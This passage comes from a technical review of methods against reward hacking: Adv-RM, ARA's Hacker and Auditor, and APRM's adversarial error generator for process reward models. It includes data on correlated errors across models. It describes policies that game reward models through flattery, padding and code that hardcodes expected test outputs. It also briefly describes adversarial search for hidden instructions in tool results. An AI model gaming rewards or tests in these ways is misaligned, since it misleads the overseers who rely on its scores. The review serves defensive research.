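The main test is again how training against the reward model affects a policy. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against three reward models of the same size, one ordinary and two trained with the combined method at medium and high strength. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to compare the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, showing it each pair in both orders.

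With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy from the medium-strength reward model won 46.3 percent of comparisons with the policy from the ordinary one and lost 42.6 percent. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1 percent and lost 39.9 percent. These differences are statistically reliable but small, at 0.07 and 0.10 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The policies from the robust reward models also tended to stay closer to the starting policy. Since the judge still preferred their answers, this seems to reflect less exploitation of the reward model rather than less learning.

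Strengthening adversarial training eventually lowers accuracy somewhat. The 8-billion-parameter reward models averaged 66.9 percent on two preference benchmarks with ordinary training, 67.8 percent at medium strength and 67.1 percent at high strength. On held-out preference pairs, the high-strength model's loss was 0.158, slightly worse than the ordinary model's 0.157. Yet policies trained with the high-strength model beat those trained with the ordinary one, and the judge found no reliable difference between the high-strength and medium-strength policies. Accuracy alone would have given a developer almost no reason to prefer the high-strength reward model to the ordinary one.

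The method also takes fairly little compute because it doesn't train an adversarial policy. Combined training of a 3-billion-parameter reward model took about nine hours on four H100 GPUs, which are newer and faster than the A100s used in the Adv-RM experiments.

### Later use

Other researchers have used both Adv-RM and adversarial training more broadly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* compares its own method with others, including Adv-RM, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies adversarial training to models that score reasoning steps.

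Most of Adv-RM's developers worked at NVIDIA, whose later models give some indication of how the company handles the problem in production. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* technical report (2026), larger policies are increasingly likely to exploit the reward model, especially a smaller or weaker one. For chat training, the company therefore built a larger reward model on Nemotron 3 Ultra itself and trained it on more data. This model reasons about two responses before scoring them, although NVIDIA found that earlier reward models of this type still left substantial failures. The company also trained the chat policy in several rounds, using internal benchmarks after each round to find the policy's weaknesses and choose new data.

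NVIDIA did use an adversarial search in another part of the same model's training, which teaches it to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents and other tool results. One language model rewrites the hidden instruction until a second model follows it, and only the successful attacks go into the training data. A program can check whether the second model took the forbidden action, so this search doesn't depend on a reward model's score.

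## Errors that all the reward models share

The search in Adv-RM depends on the second reward model scoring a bad response low. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss bad responses that every reward model scores highly. More rounds don't solve this, because the search objective steers the adversarial policy away from such responses.

Suppose a user asks whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques, and one reply praises the user's insight and agrees. The target scores this reply 1.5 and the second model scores it 1.2. With λ = 10, the adversarial policy's reward for it is 1.5 − 12 = −10.5. A balanced reply with scores of 0.3 and 0 gets a reward of 0.3, as long as it passes the threshold. The adversarial policy therefore learns to avoid flattery. If both models overrate long answers, it also learns to avoid padding.

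Retraining may even strengthen a shared error slightly. Adv-RM chooses the preferred response in each new pair from responses that the target scores above average. If the target overrates flattery, those responses will tend to be more flattering than usual. The effect is probably small, because the rejected response has a much more obvious flaw.

### Flattery and length

Reward models trained on the same data can learn the same errors. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the same large preference dataset. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate a single feature, such as length or agreement with the user, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature.

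The reward models preferred the padded answer 60.1 percent of the time. Across the five features tested, their choices had an average correlation of +0.36 with the exaggerated feature, while people's choices had a correlation of −0.12. The reward model figures are averages over the four models, so they show a common tendency but not how often all four erred on the same pair.

By contrast, the reward models chose flattering replies slightly less often than people did, although they disagreed with the human majority on about 40 percent of individual pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering reply roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. Replacing the second reward model with one of these judges could therefore make the search worse at finding flattery.

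In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied a more harmful kind of agreement, in which the response endorses a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and the rates were similar for reward models with different architectures.

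They also derive how such a gap affects a policy. If a fraction p of the starting policy's responses agree with the user, and agreeing responses score higher by an average of Δ, then light training changes the fraction by about

p(1 − p) × Δ / β

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With p = 0.3, Δ = 0.5 and β = 1, the share of agreeing responses rises from 30 to about 40 percent. If every member of an ensemble has the same gap of 0.5, their mean has it too, and a penalty on disagreement takes nothing off.

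### How a developer would notice

The typical sign of shared errors is that the search stops finding anything while people still see reward hacking. The search could also find nothing because few mistakes remain or because it was too weak. The developer can't detect shared errors from scores alone, so they have to read what an ordinary policy writes when trained on the new reward model.

Shared errors can be easier to detect with simple measurements, such as the average length of replies and the share that agree with a false claim. If either keeps rising with the reward while people's ratings stay flat or fall, the reward model is still rewarding something it shouldn't.

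The developer can then collect the late responses that people judged worse than the starting policy's and score them with both reward models. Suppose the target's normalised scores average 1.4. If the second model's average is 1.2, the two models share the error, and a longer search with the same pair won't help. If the second model's average is −1, the models disagree about these responses, and a stronger search might find them.

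### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two language models choose the same answer when both are wrong. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). On HuggingFace, when both models were wrong, they chose the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Helm, the figures were 60 and 33 percent.

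Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. But an ensemble has a problem whenever most of its models choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

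More accurate models may make more similar mistakes. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. A one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised this agreement by about 5.5 points. Two excellent reward models from different companies could therefore still share many errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tests a setup closer to an ensemble. Nine language-model judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges.

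Many of these items are ambiguous even to people, which could make the judges look more alike than they are. However, on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges still had an effective size of only 2.67. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, a task much closer to reward modelling, their effective size was 1.99. The panel chose the better response 92.7 percent of the time, while its best member did so 95.5 percent of the time. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors on the sentence task more alike.

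All three studies tested general-purpose language models, not reward models trained on preference pairs. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward heads on the same data and got clearly different scores from them, so sharing training data doesn't remove all disagreement. But ensemble members can differ in their individual errors and still share a large one. The four reward models that Afrin and Shihab measured had an effective size of about 1.5, which suggests that reward models are no more independent than judges.

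### A Hacker and an Auditor

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, by Mohammad Beigi and colleagues, proposes a method (ARA) that needs no second reward model. It trains a small network, the Auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations, which are the numbers the reward model computes just before it produces a score. These activations may contain information that is missing from the score.

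The Auditor learns by competing with a second language model, the Hacker, which starts as a copy of the starting policy. For each response, the Hacker earns

r + 0.5 × log A

minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Here r is the reward model's score and A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuinely good. An A of 0.9 costs the Hacker only 0.05, while an A of 0.1 costs it 1.15. The Hacker therefore looks for responses that score highly and also get past the Auditor.

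To train the Auditor, Beigi and colleagues need examples of good and bad responses. The good ones are responses that people preferred in the original data, which the researchers also checked against a measure of success for each task. The bad ones come from the Hacker. Since some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are good, the researchers select suspects with the formula

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

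G measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then G = (4 − 2) / (2 − 1) = 2. G is zero if the Hacker's response doesn't outscore the preferred one.

C is the cosine of the angle between two directions in activation space, one from the rejected response to the preferred response and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. It is 1 if the Hacker's response improves on the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does, and 0 if the directions are unrelated. With G = 2, a response has a suspicion of 0.2 if C = 0.9 and 1.8 if C = 0.1.

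The Hacker and the Auditor have to improve at similar speeds. At first the Auditor gets one update for every five of the Hacker's. Later it trains only while the Hacker is fooling it. A store of up to 1,000 earlier exploits keeps the Auditor from forgetting them.

When this contest ends, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on a scaled reward:

scaled reward = r × A^γ

γ was 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for coding. In a test on 500 high-scoring good responses and 500 high-scoring exploits, the reward model could hardly distinguish the two groups, averaging 0.91 for the good responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor averaged 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ = 2 and these average values, the reward would be 0.72 for a good response and 0.04 for an exploit.

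Multiplication makes sense only if a score of zero means a worthless response. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, and a score of −2 would rise to −0.09 if the Auditor gave the response 0.21. The averages above suggest that the researchers used a scale on which this seldom matters, but a developer would need to choose such a scale deliberately.

The Auditor could also have learned to recognise who wrote a response, since its good examples come from the preference data and its bad ones from the Hacker. It can't be detecting only authorship, because then it would have suppressed nearly everything the policy wrote, and the trained policy remained helpful. But relying partly on authorship may still have made the Auditor look more accurate in the test than it would be on the policy's own responses.

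### The comparison with Adv-RM

Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on three kinds of reward hacking. They measured sycophancy by how often a policy abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming by how often it passes visible tests by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. They measured length in tokens. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The helpfulness scores come from the sycophancy experiment.

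| Training | Sycophancy, percent | Code gaming, percent | Length, tokens | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1 | 3.8 | 142 | 44.8 |
| Plain PPO | 67.6 | 56.9 | 341 | 79.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8 | 43.7 | 261 | 70.1 |
| Ensemble mean | 49.8 | 40.6 | 219 | 66.9 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 36.4 | 198 | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 32.3 | 184 | 70.4 |
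| Full ARA | 36.4 | 18.4 | 157 | 78.6 |

ARA reduced all three kinds of hacking the most and kept almost all of the helpfulness that plain PPO gained. The last three rows ranked in the same order for hacking on the two other models tested, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

The row for the retrained reward model helps separate the effect of better examples from the effect of the Auditor. This model uses the Hacker's responses as extra training data, in roughly the way Adv-RM uses its own. Sycophancy was 4.5 points lower than with Adv-RM and code gaming was 4.1 points lower, an estimate of what the better examples contribute. Using an Auditor instead of retraining lowered sycophancy by another 6.7 points and code gaming by another 13.9. The Auditor therefore accounts for about 60 percent of ARA's advantage over Adv-RM on sycophancy and 77 percent on code gaming.

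The separation isn't perfect, because the Hacker found its examples by competing with the Auditor. Helpfulness was also 2.4 points lower with the reward model retrained on these better examples than with Adv-RM.

The formula for selecting suspects matters less than the Auditor itself. Without any filter, sycophancy was 40.3 percent and code gaming 27.9 percent, both lower than with the retrained reward model. Selecting by G alone lowered the rates to 38.1 and 21.7 percent, and adding the comparison of directions lowered them to the final 36.4 and 18.4 percent.

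### Whether shared bias explains the gap

Beigi and colleagues argue that Adv-RM's results are weaker because its two reward models learned the same biases from the same data, so disagreement between them cannot expose fluent exploits such as flattery. This explanation fits how the search works and the evidence on correlated errors. It would also explain why Adv-RM finds gibberish and missing punctuation so reliably, since the preference data does little to make reward models agree about such text.

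However, the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. The researchers could have scored the Hacker's exploits with both of Adv-RM's reward models and counted how often both scores were high. Without that count, we can't rule out that the gap came from a search that was too short or a poor choice of λ. The explanation is also hard to judge because the paper's one-line description of its Adv-RM baseline doesn't identify the second model.

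The results also suggest that the reward models share only some of their errors. If they shared all of them, neither an ensemble nor Adv-RM should reduce sycophancy much, yet Adv-RM cut it by 20 points compared with plain PPO. Some of this reduction may come from a KL penalty. If the Adv-RM run included the same penalty as the third row of the table, Adv-RM itself contributed only 6.2 points on sycophancy and 7.3 on code gaming.

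There are other reasons to treat the comparison with caution. ARA's developers ran it, and they had more reason to tune their own method than Adv-RM. ARA also had the advantage of good examples that had passed a check against task metrics, which Adv-RM doesn't use. Unlike Adv-RM, which needs only the reward model's scores, ARA needs access to its activations, so it can't audit a model that is available only through an interface that returns scores.

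The check on good examples may be essential for catching flattery. If people preferred a flattering response, the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one points partly toward flattery, so an even more flattering response from the Hacker has a C close to 1 and a suspicion close to 0. The preferred response would also train the Auditor to treat flattery as good, unless the check removed it for being incorrect. Beigi and colleagues accept that flaws in the preference data may need a different remedy.

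Evidence from a different task gives limited support for reading activations. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* compared pairs of language models judging whether claims were true. Both models in a pair accepted 9.1 percent of the false claims when simple classifiers read their activations, and 13.3 percent when the models answered in text. The classifiers made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were just as correlated as those in the text answers. A detector for shared errors became much less accurate on unfamiliar datasets.

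ARA's Auditor has a similar weakness. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, but neither did much better than chance on code gaming. A developer would need some idea of which kinds of hacking matter in order to train the Auditor on them.

### What outside evidence adds

A reward model of different origin is the easiest addition to Adv-RM, but its benefit may be small. For two judges that accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, with a correlation of ρ between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

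p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier. If each judge accepts 20 percent of false claims, that drop would reduce the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each judge's error rate to 15 percent would reduce the share to 6.8 percent. In the paper's data, pairing different families lowered the share from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with that classifier and didn't lower it with another. A second reward model should therefore rarely make the kind of error the developer worries about, whatever its family.

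Exact checks are better where they exist. A program that runs hidden tests doesn't reward flattery or length, and it can show that a response is wrong even when every reward model scores it highly. Afrin and Shihab recommend combining an exact check with a separate judge model when estimating shared error, because two related language models may make the same mistakes. Guaranteeing the accuracy of the estimate takes a lot of data. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the error variance they were estimating was about 0.017. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

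People can judge responses that no program can check, and their mistakes seem to be more varied than the reward models'. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten people have an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of its nine models, although the estimate treats all annotators as interchangeable. But people are not an independent check on flattery if the reward models learned from human ratings to score it highly. Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to annotators who favour agreement, perhaps because it seems supportive or because they share the user's false belief. They suggest that the bias may be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this. Asking annotators whether a claim is true, instead of which answer they prefer, would at least stop them from rating an answer's tone directly.

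Once people have identified a shared error, developers can write training pairs that target it without any search. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected responses to exaggerate a known bias and used them as the rejected half of new pairs. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points on vague answers and 17.1 on jargon, but only 3.4 on length. On flattery it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, because the reward models had already been choosing flattering replies less often than people did.

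## Training an error generator and a process reward model together

In mathematics, a worked solution can provide evidence that is independent of the reward models. If a program can tell that a rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with the correct step, finding mistakes no longer depends on two reward models disagreeing.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use this idea in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. Their method, APRM, trains an error generator against a process reward model. The generator rewrites correct steps as convincing wrong ones, and the reward model learns to detect them. Adv-RM finishes a search before it retrains the reward model, whereas APRM alternates between training its two models every few updates.

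### How the game works

Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B. The problems come from MATH, a dataset of competition problems with worked solutions. Each round has four parts:

1. The generator receives a correct step from a worked solution and writes a changed version of it.
2. A rule-based checker compares the new step with the original and labels it correct or wrong.
3. The process reward model reads the problem, the solution so far and the new step, and accepts or rejects the step.
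4. Both models receive a payoff.

| New step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's payoff | Reward model's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Correct | Accepts | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct | Rejects | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The generator loses a point whenever its step is still correct, so it can't avoid a penalty by changing only the wording. The game is general-sum because the two models' payoffs don't always add up to the same number.

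Once the generator reliably writes wrong steps, a reward model trained only on those steps could earn +1 every time by rejecting everything, which would make it useless. Juneja and colleagues avoid this by taking half of the reward model's training examples from the worked solutions, so that rejecting everything earns an average of 0. The other half are errors from the current generator and from earlier versions of it. The older errors keep the reward model from forgetting mistakes it has already learned to catch.

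Training uses PPO. One model gets five updates while the other stays frozen, and then they swap. Each model also has a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards it for spreading probability over many outputs. Both terms have a weight of 0.01 and discourage the generator from repeating a single kind of error.

### The optimistic update

Two models that train against each other can end up chasing each other in circles, because every update changes the problem the opponent faces. APRM therefore uses a modified gradient step, optimistic gradient descent-ascent:

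z(t+1) = z(t) − η [ 2F(z(t)) − F(z(t−1)) ]

Here z contains the weights of both models, η is the learning rate, and F collects the gradients of the two losses. The bracket equals the current gradient plus the change since the previous one. Each model's weights therefore move as if the gradient were about to change by the same amount again, which partly accounts for the other model's next update.

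In a simple example, one player chooses x and earns xy, while the other chooses y and earns −xy. The equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own choice, is x = y = 0. Suppose both start nearby and update at the same time with η = 0.1. Each ordinary gradient step takes them 0.5 percent further from the equilibrium, so after 500 steps they are 12 times as far away as they started. After 500 optimistic steps, the distance shrinks to about 8 percent of its starting value.

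### Errors that get harder to spot

Juneja and colleagues trace what the generator does on one problem. A die has faces numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, every odd number on the die doubles. If it is even, every even number halves. What is the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll?

An odd first roll has a probability of 1/3 and turns the die into 2, 2, 6, 4, 6, 8, which has two 2s. An even first roll has a probability of 2/3 and turns it into 1, 1, 3, 2, 3, 4, which has one. The answer is

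(1/3 × 2/6) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9

After 500 updates, the generator's error is a simple miscount: it puts three odd and three even numbers on the die. After 1,000, it misreads the rule and doubles every number when the first roll is odd. After 3,000, it works out both cases correctly, including their probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, but then takes a plain average:

(2/6 + 1/6) / 2 = 1/4

Every calculation in this version is right, and the answer is close to 2/9. A reader could easily miss the mistake, which is giving the two cases equal weight.

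### What the checker can and can't judge

The checker first checks that the new step is a plausible variant of the original. The new step must be between half and twice the original's length, and the edit distance, roughly the share of the text that has to change to turn one version into the other, can be at most 0.35. Their meanings, compared using a small language model, must also be similar but not nearly identical.

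Where the checker can extract formulas, it then tests whether the two steps are algebraically equivalent and whether they give the same numbers. It also looks for division by zero and other illegal operations, theorems applied where their conditions don't hold, inconsistent units, and variables that have changed meaning.

The printed rules can't be exactly the ones used in training. Read literally, they label a step wrong only if all the error tests find a problem, so an arithmetic error without a units error would count as correct. The late error in the die problem doesn't fit the rules either. It is 382 characters long and the correct step printed with it is 213, so the edit distance is at least 169/382, or 0.44. Perhaps the checker compared it with a later step of the worked solution.

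A more serious problem is that a step can be valid and still differ from the worked solution. Suppose the worked solution gives a probability of 1/3 that the first roll is odd, and the generator writes that it is even with probability 2/3. The new step is true, but if the checker labels it as wrong because the numbers don't match, the reward model loses a point for accepting it and the generator gains one. The generator can therefore earn points with true statements, and the reward model can avoid losing points only by learning to reject valid steps that differ from the worked solution.

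Some evidence suggests that this didn't do serious damage. On a sample of the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, APRM agreed with people more often than the other reward models did.

Errors that the checker misses cause the opposite harm, because the reward model then loses a point for rejecting a wrong step. This may explain why APRM often accepts theorems used where their conditions aren't met, which is the main weakness that Juneja and colleagues report. They suspect that the generator is too small to produce such errors. But the generator would also stop producing them if the checker kept labelling them as correct, and it is hard for a program to recognise every condition of every theorem in ordinary text.

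In one of their examples, a solver uses Jensen's inequality to prove that

a/(1+a²) + b/(1+b²) + c/(1+c²) ≤ 3/2

for positive numbers that add up to 3. Jensen's inequality requires the function x/(1+x²) to be concave over the whole range, but it is concave only up to √3. The conclusion is still true, because each of the three terms is at most 1/2. Labels based on the final answer would have missed this error too.

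The other example asks whether the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n converges, where ⌊√n⌋ is the square root of n rounded down. The solver applies a test for series whose signs alternate from one term to the next. The signs here change only in blocks, but APRM accepted the step. The paper's comment on the example also wrongly says that the series converges conditionally. The block from n = k² to k² + 2k has 2k + 1 terms of about 1/k each, so each block adds or subtracts about 2 and the series diverges.

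### Checking a step by whether a solver can recover

An error can also be confirmed without a reference solution. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had trained a similar pair of models a few months earlier, a "sneaky generator" that corrupts steps and a critic that writes a short analysis before giving its verdict. To check a corrupted step, they have a solver finish the problem many times from the original step and many times from the corrupted one. They count the corrupted step as wrong if the solver succeeds at least 75 percent of the time from the original step and never from the corrupted one.

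This test doesn't penalise a valid step for being different, since the solver can still reach the answer. But it takes many attempts per step, and it leaves out errors that the solver sometimes corrects. It can also mislabel a correct step if the solver has difficulty continuing from it. If the solver has a 20 percent chance of finishing from a valid but awkward step, eight attempts will all fail 17 percent of the time.

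The experiments with *SPC* support APRM's penalty for steps that are still correct. When Chen and colleagues stopped treating failed corruptions as bad examples, the share of the generator's steps that made the solver fail fell from 21.5 percent before adversarial training to 12.1 percent. With the penalty, it rose to as much as 33.6 percent.

The researchers also found that the two models need to be well matched. One round of training raised the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, from 70.8 to 76.8 percent. After that round, the generator fooled the new critic only 13.2 percent of the time, and a second round with this pair lowered accuracy to 72.0 percent. When the researchers instead paired the generator with the earlier critic, which it fooled 32.5 percent of the time, and trained on data from both rounds, accuracy rose to 77.7 percent.

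APRM gives the error generator and the reward model the same number of updates, even when one is outperforming the other. Keeping errors from earlier generators adds variety but doesn't make a weak generator stronger.

### Does the training have to converge?

Juneja and colleagues say that APRM provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. They say it converges at a linear rate, so the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed percentage with each update.

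The KL penalty and the entropy bonus make each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy, so when the opponent's strategy is fixed, each player has a single best response and a gradient that leads toward it. From this they conclude that the game is strongly monotone. That doesn't follow, because concavity only covers changes to one player's strategy at a time, and strong monotonicity also depends on how the players affect each other. If the game were strongly monotone, optimistic updates with a small enough learning rate would converge linearly.

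Two players with simple quadratic payoffs are enough to show the gap:

player 1 chooses x and earns axy − (τ/2)x²

player 2 chooses y and earns bxy − (τ/2)y²

Each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own choice for any τ above 0. The gradients of the two losses are

F(x, y) = (τx − ay, τy − bx)

Strong monotonicity requires that for any two points, the difference in F multiplied by the difference in position is at least some positive constant times the squared distance. If the points differ by Δx and Δy, the product is

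τ(Δx² + Δy²) − (a + b)ΔxΔy

In the worst case, Δx and Δy have the same size and the product is (τ − |a + b|/2) times the squared distance. The game is therefore strongly monotone only if

τ > |a + b| / 2

In a zero-sum game, b = −a, so any positive τ is enough. If a and b are both 1, τ has to exceed 1. With τ = 0.01 and x = y, each player's payoff rises at a rate of 0.99x as that player moves further from zero. The two players drive each other away from the equilibrium at zero, and the optimistic update doesn't stop them.

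In *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this condition for games where players choose from a list of actions. In their model, a player's probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(payoff/T), where T is the exploration rate. Learning always converges if T exceeds half the norm (a measure of size) of the matrix of the two players' summed payoffs.

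For a simplified APRM, that matrix contains the sums in the payoff table. In this version, the generator only chooses whether its step is wrong or correct, and the reward model accepts or rejects the step with no information about which it is. The sums are 0, 1, 0 and −2, so the norm is √5 and T has to exceed 1.12. APRM's two regularisation weights add up to 0.02. Raising their sum to 1.12 would do harm, because an entropy bonus that strong would make the reward model accept a wrong step 14 percent of the time even if it could identify the error with certainty.

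Training may still converge when this condition isn't met. In the stripped-down game, the players' interests are opposed, and multiplying the generator's payoffs by four makes the game equivalent to a zero-sum one. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) shows that learning in such rescaled zero-sum games converges at any positive exploration rate. Here, however, it converges to a generator that nearly always writes wrong steps and a reward model that rejects nearly everything. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that the reward model is good, and the correct steps in the training data matter more.

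This argument doesn't settle what happens in the real game, which is much larger because the reward model reads each step and can treat it differently. A general theorem is unlikely to help either. *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis, 2022) proves that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when every player's payoff is strongly concave. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria in general, and its hardest problems have no known efficient algorithm. If strong concavity alone guaranteed fast convergence, every problem in PPAD could be solved efficiently.

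The paper cites Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, among others, for the link between regularisation and linear convergence. But their game is constant-sum, and they prove only a slower rate, in which the KL remaining after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.01 and APRM's 5,000 training updates, that bound would be about 16, too loose to be useful. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) does prove a linear rate for a regularised game of this kind. It also notes that stronger regularisation speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium further from that of the original game.

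The proof also assumes exact gradients and simultaneous updates, while APRM estimates its gradients from samples and updates one model at a time. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge another gap in a footnote. Their proof that an equilibrium exists concerns probabilities over outputs, but a neural network may have no single set of weights that produces those probabilities, and gradient training may not find the weights if they exist. They also say they don't claim to find the equilibrium, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of provable convergence. The case for APRM therefore depends on its experiments.

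### Results on mathematics problems

In the main experiment, a solver writes its solution one step at a time, and the process reward model judges each step. The solver gets at most five attempts per step. The strongest competing reward model is ReST-MCTS, which learns from solutions generated by tree search and estimates a step's quality from whether it leads to the right final answer. Juneja and colleagues rebuilt it on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows APRM's gain over ReST-MCTS in percentage points.

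| Solver | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME25 | AMC | Mean of the five | Difference between printed averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.2 | +1.2 | +5.1 | +3.5 | +3.3 | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | +4.7 | +5.7 | +2.3 | +2.0 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.8 | +4.1 | +6.4 | +1.3 | −0.4 | +1.9 | +12.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.4 | +2.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +1.7 |
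| All four | −0.9 | +3.1 | +5.2 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +2.3 | +4.6 |

The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 3.4 points, but the gain is 2.3 points when calculated from the individual scores and 4.6 points when calculated from the printed averages.

Most of the difference comes from Gemma-3-27B, where the printed averages are 12.6 points apart. That can't be right, because the largest of the five gains being averaged is 6.4 points. Most of the paper's averages are consistent with weighting each test by its number of problems, which would make the ReST-MCTS average 82.6 instead of the printed 72.6. This looks like a typing error, but it affects one of the paper's conclusions. Juneja and colleagues report that ReST-MCTS becomes worse than simple prompting with the larger Gemma solver, while APRM keeps helping. With the corrected average, ReST-MCTS also helps with that solver.

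Some results also seem to be mislabeled. The paper reports its largest gain, 5.3 points, on JEEBench, but this figure fits OlympiadBench. The AIME25 and AMC column labels are probably swapped. AIME 2025 had 30 problems, but the prompting methods' scores in the AIME25 column fit a test with 83 (85.5 percent is 71 out of 83), and their scores in the AMC column fit a test with 30.

APRM still did better than ReST-MCTS in 15 of the 20 comparisons. It never did better on MATH500, whose problems resemble its training data, and it gained most on OlympiadBench, where the problems are unlike that data. This pattern supports the claim that a changing supply of errors helps a reward model generalise. But the gains are modest. If OlympiadBench had 236 problems, as the weighting suggests, a five-point gain is about 12 problems.

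In one of the examples, APRM rejected an invalid step that ReST-MCTS accepted. The solver had to evaluate (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1, cancelled the factor x − 1 and got 5. This is the limit as x approaches 1, but the expression is undefined at x = 1, where the cancellation divides by zero. The expected answer was also 5, so judging the step by the answer it led to would not reveal the error.

### Science problems and ablations

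On SciBench, a set of university-level chemistry, physics and mathematics problems, APRM scored 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than ReST-MCTS with each of the four solvers. With Gemma-3-12B, however, both reward models did worse than Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method in which the solver proposes several next steps and evaluates them itself. Tree of Thoughts solved 47.6 percent of the problems, compared with 43.2 percent for APRM and 41.8 for ReST-MCTS. Evidently, a process reward model can limit a solver's performance on material unlike the reward model's training data.

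The ablations, which remove parts of the method, used GPT-OSS-20B as the solver.

| Version | MATH | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full APRM | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 85.2 |
| Without the entropy bonus | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| Without the optimistic update | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| Without either | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 78.4 |

Removing the entropy bonus lowers every score by 5 percent of its value, removing the optimistic update lowers every score by 7 percent, and removing both lowers every score by 8 percent, all to within about 0.1 points. These results suggest that both parts matter, but they are strangely regular, since separate measurements on different tests would normally vary more. The SciBench results for Gemma-3-12B have a similar pattern, with APRM between 3 and 4 percent above ReST-MCTS in all ten subjects. Other researchers should repeat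 these experiments before anyone relies on the exact figures.

Juneja and colleagues also replaced both 8-billion-parameter models with Llama-2-13B, which raised average accuracy by about 3.8 points. Enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the reward model. They suggest that a larger generator produces a wider range of errors. Llama-2-13B also belongs to an older model family, so size wasn't the only difference.

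### Using APRM as a reward for training

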